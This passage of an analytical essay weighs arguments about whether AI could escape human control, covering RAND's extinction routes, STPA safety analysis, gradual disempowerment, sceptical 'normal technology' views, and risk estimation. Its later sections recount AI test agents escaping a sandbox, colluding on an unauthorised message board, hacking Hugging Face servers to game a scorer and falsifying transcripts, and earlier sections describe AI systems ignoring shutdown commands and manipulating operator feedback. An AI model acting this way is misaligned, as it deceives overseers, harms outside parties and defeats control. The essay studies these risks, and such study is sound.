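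The third route was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Carbon dioxide alone would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable, but some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases would be enough, which is less than the mass of the world's annual plastic production. The team called this a true extinction threat and a potential refutation of its hypothesis, The Sociable reports, but was unsure how AI would be instrumental in it. Anyone who tried it would have to produce chemicals on an enormous scale and hide the purpose from everyone else.

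The researchers concluded that an AI system would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough;
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it have died.

Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The team also saw that testing each route separately could understate the danger. A pathogen would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the places where people survived, and a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

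RAND's work supports, in one important respect, the view that people are the main danger. Two of the three routes looked capable of killing everyone, and neither depends on AI in principle. Vermeer therefore recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance, all of which would also help against human attackers.

The RAND report is much weaker evidence that loss of control isn't a serious security risk. Even a nuclear war that killed half of humanity would be consistent with its hypothesis about extinction. Two of the four requirements for extinction also don't apply to smaller harms. An agent could shut down a country's payment system without wanting anyone dead, and it could rely on human technicians to keep its computers running.

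### Accidents in which every part works

Safety engineering gives another reason to focus on people and institutions. Barrett and colleagues apply two linked methods from the engineer Nancy Leveson: STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a general model of accidents, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a technique for finding hazards. Both treat safety as a problem of control. A controller sends commands to a process, receives feedback about the results, and decides what to do based on a *process model*, the controller's picture of how the process works.

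If the picture is wrong or the feedback fails, an accident can happen even though nothing has broken. For instance, a driver who believes the road is dry may brake too late on ice in a car with perfect brakes. STPA looks for four kinds of unsafe command: those that are missing, unnecessary, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time. The analyst then works out what might lead a controller to make each mistake.

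Barrett and colleagues describe a case in which a controller doesn't switch off an AI system that no longer meets a safety requirement, because the controller wrongly believes the system has the goals its designers intended. They don't specify the requirement, so suppose an AI agent manages a regional power grid and must always keep some generating capacity in reserve. Its developers wanted low costs and a safe reserve, but the training rewarded only low costs. They tested the agent on mild days, when demand was too low to put the reserve at risk.

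On a cold evening the agent sells the reserve to a neighbouring region. The operators see that costs have fallen and the lights are still on, so they assume it has found a way to save money and leave it running. Then a power station fails, and nothing is available to replace it. The off switch worked and the readings were accurate, but the operators misunderstood what the agent was trying to do. A test on a simulated cold day might have helped, but a more reliable switch would not have.

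In the case Barrett and colleagues describe, the AI system also obeys commands only when they support its own goals or don't interfere with them, so it might have resisted even if the operators had understood the problem and pressed the switch. Elsewhere in the paper, AI systems manipulate the feedback their controllers receive, or reject a command by claiming that the person who gave it is an impostor. The AI system may therefore have caused the operators' misunderstanding, in which case it is misleading to blame them for what has so far looked like a human mistake.

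Barrett and colleagues draw some encouragement from large organisations, where a chief executive controls thousands of employees who together know far more than any one person. Engineers have applied STPA to such systems. The researchers acknowledge that AI systems may differ from people in speed and in how widely they can deceive. Their detailed analysis covers only one simple arrangement, in which people oversee a system that contains AI, and leaves out malicious people and interactions among several AI agents. Whether the method would work for AI far beyond human ability remains an open question.

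### Can an AI system use people instead of replacing them?

An AI system that can mislead its operators might also mislead other people. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies threats to human survival, builds on this point in its reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It argues that an AI system could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do what it can't do itself. It also argues that seizing power requires killing far fewer people than causing extinction does. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died, roughly 0.01 percent of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. Once in control, an AI system could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed.

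The point about hiring is convincing for most physical tasks. People already do paid work for strangers online, and a courier or a contract laboratory may not know who the customer is. RAND took this into account. Persuasion is one of its four requirements, and The Sociable reports that the researchers allowed for either human help or capable robots. Hired helpers can't meet the last requirement, though, because a plague that killed everyone would kill them too. Robots might meet it, and RAND has separately warned that millions of them could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI system.

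The Rotterdam example is less convincing. The Dutch surrendered to a country that had already invaded them and could send more bombers the next day. Germany then had soldiers and officials to run the occupation. The 0.01 percent figure leaves out all of this, and an AI system would need something comparable, such as human allies who kept obeying it for years.

For harm short of extinction, the reply largely succeeds. A system that could pay or persuade a few people in the right jobs would not need robots, an army or a plan to survive without humanity. People would still carry out some of the steps, but those who didn't know what they were helping with would not really have decided to cause the harm.

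Even so, any of those people might become suspicious, and their employers can run checks. A company that screens DNA orders, or a bank that requires two employees to approve a large transfer, has a chance to stop the harm whether a terrorist or an AI system is behind it.

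## The case that control is lost gradually, through dependence

A rule that two bank employees must approve a large transfer helps only if they can tell a bad transfer from a good one. If they rely on an AI system to tell them, the rule remains but people no longer really make the decision. Some researchers think a whole society could lose control this way, without a rogue AI system or an attack. Their argument is mostly about social systems, including the economy, the state and culture. Only some definitions of loss of control include such cases.

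### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In a *decisive* catastrophe, a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. In an *accumulative* one, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. These disruptions come from many ordinary AI systems, and damage to one part of society makes other parts less able to cope. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission does little harm by itself.

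Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, surveillance is everywhere, and people struggle to tell real recordings from fakes. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

This is a thought experiment, not a forecast. One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered within a few years, so the example only partly supports this reply.

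Her scenario still needs a cyberattack to cause the collapse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a loss of control that needs no such event.

### Why institutions might stop serving people

The argument is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. This gives people leverage, because they can strike, refuse an order or take their money elsewhere. If AI systems could do most of the work, people would have less leverage even if their legal rights stayed the same.

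Control can be lost gradually without anyone intending it. A company may replace its staff with AI only because a rival has done so, and a company that refuses may go out of business. Every AI system involved might do exactly what its owner wants, so switching one off would not solve the problem. Chin classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. Much of the risk management would therefore have to address how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs.

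When one institution fails people, they can usually turn to another. Workers who lose their jobs can vote for a party that promises to help them, and citizens whose government ignores them can go to the press. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these remedies would weaken at the same time. Unemployed workers would have little money to give to a party, while AI companies might give a great deal, and AI systems might write most of the news that voters read.

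Writers disagree about where the process would start. Chin's example begins with lost jobs. *Memetic Capture* (2026) begins with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It claims that social media algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but its only citation for this is from 2014, which is weak support for a claim about the effects of a decade of social media.

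States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such states have little reason to look after their citizens, and that states living on AI taxes would be similar. Its examples are Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, where it says most citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil pays for extensive public services. But these two countries may illustrate gradual disempowerment better than a poor country would, since their citizens can live comfortably without much say in government. Norway, by contrast, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, but it still needed its people's work, and a largely automated economy might not.

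The paper proposes that governments pass a tax on AI use while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. The revenue could support people who had lost their jobs, but it would also make governments more dependent on AI companies, which is part of the problem the tax is supposed to solve.

### A tax office that can't check its own decisions

In May 2024, the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) had 43 AI models of its own in use. It used AI for tasks such as analysing data for signs that taxpayers might not be complying with the rules. An audit published by the Australian National Audit Office in February 2025 found that 74 percent of the models still lacked a completed data ethics assessment in August 2024, although the ATO's own rules required one. The auditors also found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the 14 models introduced since July 2023, and concluded that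 the ATO lacked an adequate central view of where it was using AI.

These findings show that the office neglected to check its models, not that it was unable to. To see how neglect might turn into inability, suppose a tax office uses a model to flag doubtful claims for work expenses. At first, experienced officers examine every flagged claim. The model is usually right, so the office lets it reject small claims without review, and when the officers retire, nobody replaces them. Taxpayers start using AI to write longer and more elaborate claims, which makes it harder to go back to checking by hand. The office then adds one model to write the reasons for each rejection and another to handle appeals.

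A few years later, an auditor asks whether the office has been wrongly rejecting nurses' claims. The staff can give a clear, well-written answer, but only by asking the models. Parliament could order the office to switch the models off, but then millions of people would wait months for their refunds.

An institution can depend on a technology without losing control of its decisions. Tax offices have relied on computers for decades and couldn't process millions of returns on paper, but they kept control because their staff could work out any single return by hand and correct the program if it was wrong. An office that could do neither would have lost control of its decisions, even if most of them were still right. One way to check for this would be to have staff decide a random sample of cases without AI, then compare their decisions with the models'.

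Outside oversight worked in the Australian case. The auditors found the faults, and the ATO (2025) accepted all seven of their recommendations. Fixing the faults will take longer, and the ATO planned to have performance monitoring across all its models only by December 2026.

Other Australian public bodies have also adopted AI faster than they have set up oversight of it. *AI governance in government*, by the law firm Mallesons, reports audit office figures showing that of 56 bodies that used AI in 2023–24, 36 had policies for governing it and 15 had policies for checking that it worked properly. The figures give little indication of whether staff could still do the work themselves.

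The ANAO also uses AI, including Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant for office work. It logs its use of Copilot and keeps a register of its AI tools. Using these tools does no obvious harm to its audits. But if auditors could examine an AI model only with the help of another, their check would be less independent, particularly if both models had the same faults.

Amodei's statement that AI models write most of the code at major AI firms suggests that these firms rely heavily on AI. It does not show whether their engineers could still understand and change that code without AI, which matters more for control than who wrote it.

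### How far individuals defer to AI

The largest study of individual users, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used an automated tool that protects users' privacy to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, or their judgements or actions don't reflect their own values. Losing a skill doesn't necessarily count, because someone who uses satellite navigation and has forgotten how to steer by the stars is no less able to go where they want.

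The researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what someone did afterwards. The most common severe form, potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked for the exact words of romantic messages, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and seemed to send them almost unchanged. A few later regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

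A low rate can still affect many people. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, 100 million conversations would include 100,000 with severe potential. The researchers also found that, among conversations with user feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They don't know why, though the kind of people who give feedback may have changed. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. This is worrying because developers often train models on what users like, so training could encourage the behaviour.

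Two of the four authors were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their results don't obviously favour either pair's interests, because the rates are low but rising.

One person's love messages are very different from a society that can't govern itself, but Sharma and colleagues suggest that work could connect them. Before AI replaces people, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people who work without it. If the teams that use AI win because they are faster, but their members mostly approve what the AI proposes, more and more important work could reflect values that nobody on the team holds. This is plausible, but the study of private conversations doesn't test it.

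### Resistance, competition and elections

Another objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group consider only feedback that makes matters worse, and that society in their scenarios slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. As examples of resistance, he cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and recent strikes in the creative industries for rules on the use of AI. He also doubts that the loss would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, because the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions.

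Jedlička is right that the scenarios underestimate resistance, but resistance doesn't always succeed. By his own account, the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Striking writers have power because studios need scripts, and they would have less if AI could write good ones. Jedlička says Kulveit and colleagues also assume that security forces equipped with AI would prevent a revolution. People would therefore do best to resist early, while others still need their work, and secure rules that outlast their bargaining power.

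When banks compete, a customer treated badly by one bank's AI system can move to another, as long as the customer has money and the other bank is better. But competition is also why companies feel they have to replace their staff with AI.

Elections are a stronger safeguard, since voters can dismiss a government that lets AI run public services badly. But elections don't always give voters much control, and Schedler points out in *Elections Without Democracy* that authoritarian rulers have used them too. Huq and Ginsburg (2018) describe how democracies can decay without a coup, as competitive elections and political rights gradually erode. These examples support the claim that control can be lost gradually. In most such cases, though, control passes to a leader or party that wants it, so opponents know whom to oppose. It would be harder to organise against thousands of separate decisions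 to use AI.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that people could keep formal authority after losing any real influence. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, though the king has no say over taxes. However, English kings lost that power through a civil war, the execution of Charles I and a revolution, so the loss was obvious at the time.

### Whether people could take control back

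*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical reply to Kulveit and colleagues, suggests that people might be able to deal with the problems as they emerge. For example, an agency that regretted relying on AI could hire people again. Rehiring is easy while former staff are still available and the old procedures still work. After ten years it would be slow and expensive, and a government might put it off for as long as the AI system seemed to work. Agencies could make it easier to switch back by having some staff do the work without AI, much as pilots practise flying without the autopilot.

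The same critic doubts that handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad, because people are selfish and make mistakes, and a well-aligned AI system might govern better. The critic also guesses that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

An AI system might well make better decisions than a poor official, but calling it "aligned" leaves open whose goals it serves. A tax office's model could be perfectly aligned with the office's wish to collect more money and still treat taxpayers unfairly, so taxpayers would need a way to have it corrected. Handing over decisions is much less dangerous if people can take back the power to make them.

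### How anyone could test the account

A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and more empirical claims. The complaint is fair, because someone who believes in gradual disempowerment can treat good service from AI as a sign of growing dependence and bad service as a sign that the decline has begun. Kasirzadeh considers a similar objection, that the build-up of small harms may be too complex to track. She replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring and look for early warning signs, which is sensible but leaves open what result would count against her view.

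*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the claim somewhat easier to test by counting people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost real influence and have no realistic way to restore it. It scores influence from 0 (none) to 1 (strong) and rates the chance of permanent loss separately. People under a dictatorship might score low today but have a good chance of recovering their influence. The score depends partly on value judgements, such as which decisions matter and whose influence counts.

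Nobody can confirm that a loss of control is permanent until it is too late, but researchers could test the earlier steps. They could check every few years whether agencies can still decide cases without AI, whether outsiders can find errors, and whether the agencies then correct them. They could also study whether governments that rely more on workers' taxes respond better to voters. If agencies kept passing those checks as they used more AI, the case for gradual loss of control would be much weaker.

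## The case that the catastrophe scenarios are overstated

People can lose control through dependence only if institutions hand their work over to AI, which sceptics expect to happen slowly. Sceptics also doubt the faster scenarios, in which one AI system escapes and does harm in many domains. Most accept that AI can do harm, but they think ordinary obstacles, such as safety rules, locked laboratories and incompatible computers, would stop most failures long before they became catastrophes.

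### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view most fully in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change most of the economy. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but deny that capability easily becomes power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment.

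A model that can explain how to run a power station has no control over one until somebody connects it to the controls or it gains access itself. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop very capable systems from gaining power, through methods including least privilege, regular audits, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety limit. People who fear superintelligence often assume that such systems will gain power, so they try instead to make sure the systems have the right aims.

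Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to reduce the risk. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for factories' productivity, because owners had to redesign whole buildings around production lines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no use to a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the illness.

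Narayanan and Kapoor think a system that takes orders too literally would fail long before it had much authority, because organisations that have seen such failures try a system on minor tasks first. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and it ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and nobody would put it in charge of a factory.

This argument works well for systems that fail openly. It is weaker for a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test, and Bengio has reported early signs of such awareness in frontier models. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that AI can also help to solve. They may be right, but safety would then depend on detection keeping up with deception, and slow adoption only gives detection more time to improve. Their analysis also excludes military AI, so it offers little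 guidance on nuclear command.

### What changed in 2026

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that they had never meant their argument about slow adoption to cover misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. They do not expect a smooth transition, and they think schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

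The same point applies to an AI system that escapes, since it doesn't need anyone to adopt it either. Slow adoption limits the authority people give to AI systems, but it does much less to stop a system that breaks in or deceives someone who already has access.

The sceptics' point about reliability has also become weaker. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor called the gap between capability and reliability a major barrier to useful agents. They still take it seriously, and helped write a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability lags behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). But in May 2026, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they and three co-authors examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. They pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google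 had not released the code, but still thought the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

The sceptics' argument from unreliability depends more on present capabilities than their other arguments do. It also applies less well to attacks than to ordinary business use, because an intruder who can keep trying can use an agent that fails nine times in ten, while a bank can't use one that makes a serious mistake one time in ten.

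These concessions came two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Other commentators have since tried to explain that attack in less dramatic terms. The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows Perrow's term for disasters that complex systems produce in ordinary operation. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from the security company Recorded Future, says security leaders should be alert, though not for the reasons OpenAI gave. Both descriptions may be correct, but neither makes loss of control less likely, because poor governance is one of the most ordinary ways it could happen.

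### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience rather than restrict who can have powerful AI. They propose paying people to find software flaws in hospitals and power grids, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and tracking dangerous materials. Like most of the Federation of American Scientists' proposals, these measures would also help against human attackers.

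Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that restrictions on AI can last. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would therefore have to control more and more, including open models and perhaps research. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that an effective pause would require surveillance and control of computing worldwide.

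Resilience would remain useful against much stronger AI, though some measures would hold up better than others. Offline backups would still let a hospital recover, but finding and fixing software flaws works only if defenders keep up. If an escaped system were far better at intrusion than any model the hospital could use, it would keep finding flaws that nobody had fixed.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and open models, partly because organisations that all rely on one model share its weaknesses. They admit that these policies might make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they want governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But releasing open models makes it harder to change course, because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

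Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that the American government has done little to build resilience. It would have to pass laws, find money and get many agencies to work together, and they don't think it is good at this. The case for choosing resilience over restriction therefore depends partly on whether governments would do it well. If a resilience programme were mostly not carried out, even a brittle restriction might be worth having for a few months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this, since they think short-term limits on access could give defenders time to prepare.

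### Friction and the variety of the internet

In September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026). The Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk reports that the founder of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre dismissed the idea that an AI model could disable the whole internet within a year, regarding it as a thought experiment presented as an evidence-based warning. The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, also cites unnamed experts who find such a takeover far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented.

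One argument against the catastrophe scenarios is that no single attack would work across the whole internet, because thousands of organisations run its networks on different equipment and software. A malicious program that exploits a flaw in one manufacturer's routers does not affect another's.

The argument that variety among systems limits an attack is convincing against a fixed program, but less so against a capable agent, which can look for a new flaw when it meets an unfamiliar router. That search takes time and may alert somebody, so variety still helps, but less as agents get better at intrusion. The internet is also less varied than it looks, because so many organisations rely on the same few providers for key services.

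More importantly, an AI system could do great harm without taking over the whole internet. The Los Angeles Times describes attacks on power grids, water systems, transport and banks that might cause billions of dollars in damage and kill some people without threatening humanity's survival. The variety argument is therefore a good reply to Amodei's phrase about taking over the internet, but a much weaker one to the claim that one system could damage several domains.

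Physical constraints would be a more reliable barrier. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that people rarely write down. A more capable AI system might waste fewer attempts, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow. It would probably also need people's help, and some of them might refuse.

That makes one of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions especially important. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. (They predict the same for forecasting political events.) They don't count getting someone to give a small bonus to charity as a test of such persuasion, since people often do that anyway.

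But if an AI system hired people without revealing its purpose, they wouldn't think they were acting against their own interests. So the physical steps could still go ahead even if the prediction were right.

Critics also complain that the worst scenarios are vague. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, but he admitted that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". When pressed, he mentioned a new virus or a hacking spree against infrastructure. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* concludes that AI poses "crisis risks", which could cause panic and deaths but not the end of civilisation.

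The vagueness of catastrophe scenarios is a fair reason to doubt them, but not a decisive one. A beginner playing a chess champion can't predict which moves will beat him, but he can be fairly sure he will lose. This analogy somewhat favors those who worry about catastrophe, because it assumes that the AI system is much more capable than humanity and that humanity has to compete on terms that suit it. Doubts about extinction, like RAND's, also don't rule out lesser catastrophes.

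### Who gains from the warnings

Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, told the Associated Press that the extinction arguments "just don't really hold water". He thinks AI companies find these arguments tempting because they help "recruit certain types of folks". He sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so he is not a hostile outsider. His employer sells protection against cyberattacks and would, if anything, profit from alarm.

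GZERO Media suggests financial motives for the warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives them a reason to build excitement about their products. They are also struggling to finance and build data centres, so a slower industry might suit them. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?* for the British think tank Chatham House, is more worried about who would benefit from the response. He wants people to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but "not as cover for entrenching US labs or escalating rivalry with Beijing". According to Al-Shorouk, he also thinks it would be reckless to completely rule out a loss of control.

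Some evidence doesn't fit the charge neatly. Mint's *AI race* reports that Anthropic raised existential concerns in its share prospectus. Companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the disclosure is neither an advertisement nor proof of sincerity. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that Amodei's policy proposals are far too mild for the catastrophes he describes. If he wanted to crush competitors with regulation, he would probably propose harsher rules. Mild proposals could suit a company that wants to look responsible without giving up much, or a person who thinks governments won't accept more.

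The charge that AI companies are self-interested is a good reason to distrust forecasts that only they can make. But it would apply equally whether AI was nearly harmless or about to escape human control, so it isn't evidence for either.

### How far experts disagree

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. According to TheWrap, he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He considers the risk from present models low but fears superintelligence that emerges when AI systems improve themselves. His estimate is therefore consistent with much of what sceptics say about today's AI.

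Other researchers' estimates vary widely. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median estimate was a 5 percent chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 percent. The survey came before most of the recent progress in AI agents.

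In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why such estimates differ by bringing together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. Most of the sceptics were forecasters with excellent records on other questions. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. After weeks of discussion, neither group had moved much towards the other.

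The participants also looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and that might change their minds, but one of the best was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups. They disagreed less about the next few years than about how quickly the world usually changes and which side has to prove its case. Much of the disagreement was about timing, because over the next thousand years the sceptics saw a 30 percent chance that AI would do humanity very severe harm, against 40 percent for the worried group.

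### Why nobody can check the numbers

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the true risk of extinction over the next decade is 10 percent or 0.1 percent. Ten years pass and everyone is still alive. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the higher figure was right falls only from 50 percent to

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 47 percent

So a decade of survival would barely help to settle the argument, and a catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it.

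Narayanan and Kapoor say a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so they advise governments to choose policies that help whichever side is right about the risk. This advice is sensible but limited, because some decisions can't wait or satisfy both sides. A government deciding whether to allow an open model must judge how dangerous it is, even if it never assigns a probability.

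According to *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a deeper problem is that nobody can list all the events that need a probability. A regulator who assesses a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but knows what liver damage is. Advanced AI may cause harms that nobody has imagined. People then tend to assume that the worst thing they have seen is about the worst that can happen.

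Their proposal draws on the American terrorism insurance programme, in which the government asks insurers to price attacks that have never happened. In one example, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the scenario specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind. The insurers estimate the property damage, lost business and cost of treating workers.

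Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI, again and again. One team writes detailed scenarios, separate underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be, and decision-makers combine the results. This gradually moves events from the unimagined to the imagined. Their starting point is a standard insurance formula for total losses up to time *t*:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

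Here N(t) is the number of harmful events by that time, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If a certain kind of event happened once every 50 years on average and cost $10 billion each time, the expected loss over a decade would be $2 billion. (The figures are only an illustration.)

Underwriters would still have to guess how often an AI system might escape, and insurers know far less about such escapes than about bombs and buildings. Vivid details can also make an unlikely scenario seem likely, which is one reason to have different people write the scenarios and price them. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't remove the uncertainty.

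It would, however, make Amodei's warning about the internet much easier to examine. The scenario writers would have to say which machines the agents took over, which banks stopped working and for how long. Sceptics could then dispute each step. A bank could also find out how long it would take to restore its systems, even if people still disagreed about the chance of extinction.

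## Have AI systems already acted outside their operators' control?

There were hardly any known cases of AI agents escaping their operators' control before 2026, but there were dozens by the end of that year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their agents had got into outsiders' computer systems without permission, mostly while the companies were training or testing them. The best documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI and an outside group each published a long report on it.

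### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent was supposed to attack a practice target inside a sealed environment. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards that its customers' models have. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage.

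Persistence was a problem because some of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that couldn't solve their task looked for ways to cheat and came across other agents while looking.

The AI testing organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had set up or joined an unauthorised message board. Between 8 and 13 July they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined the board. But of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the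 attack, over 90 percent took part in it.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents opened no customer content except five datasets that seemed related to such tests. They also got into accounts on four other online services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026).

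Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The attack was over by then. Many of the agents' runs had ended at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm flagged activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and the next day its staff realised that they and Hugging Face were investigating the same agents. OpenAI stopped the tests that day, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model.

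OpenAI had missed several chances to act earlier. On 26 May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents breaking the rules by accessing the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which on-call staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service, and the next day investigators found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI closed that route and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet a day later.

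### What the agents were trying to do

METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and found that agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some gave up their own chance of passing to run risky experiments for the others. Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that the agents might not have considered their work cheating.

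OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents already had a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would check their method. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

METR's account probably explains the agents' motives better, since it covers why agents that already had the answers kept going. But the investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, although METR says the text notes any important removal. The agents had also falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The falsifications METR found were small tests,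 but it can't rule out that it missed more convincing ones.

### Other companies and other victims

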